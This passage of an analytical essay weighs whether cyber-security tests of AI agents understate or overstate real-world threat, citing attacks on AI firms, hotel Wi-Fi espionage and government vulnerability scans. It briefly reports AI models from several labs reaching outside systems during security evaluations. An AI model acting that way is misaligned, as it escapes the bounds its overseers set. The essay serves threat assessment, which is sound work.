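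This supports the opposite view, that tests understate the threat because attackers can pick the weakest of many targets. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods, according to Martin. Weak targets are common. When the British government used AI to search its own live systems, it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

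The two views answer different questions. An agent that usually fails can still produce hundreds of victims if attackers use it against enough organisations. The number of victims depends on how many organisations attackers try and how many of those are weak, and a test score measures neither. Tests on an undefended range may therefore overstate the danger to a particular well-run ministry and still lead people to expect too few intrusions overall.

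Attackers with a fixed goal provide better evidence about particular targets. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to obtain an unreleased Claude model. The criminal stole keys from at least one AI vendor, but more than a dozen different attempts to reach the model all failed. The hacktivist also had specific political targets and got into at least a third of them. This difference is unsurprising, because political parties and media outlets are probably easier to break into than a leading AI developer. Two cases are too few to show how steeply success falls as defences improve.

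Even an attacker with a fixed goal may have a choice of weak points. The Russian espionage group wanted information from people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to reach travellers' devices, rather than attacking only their employers. A ministry's own network may be as hard to enter as Zero Energy, but attackers may still reach its staff through hotel Wi-Fi, which no published range includes.
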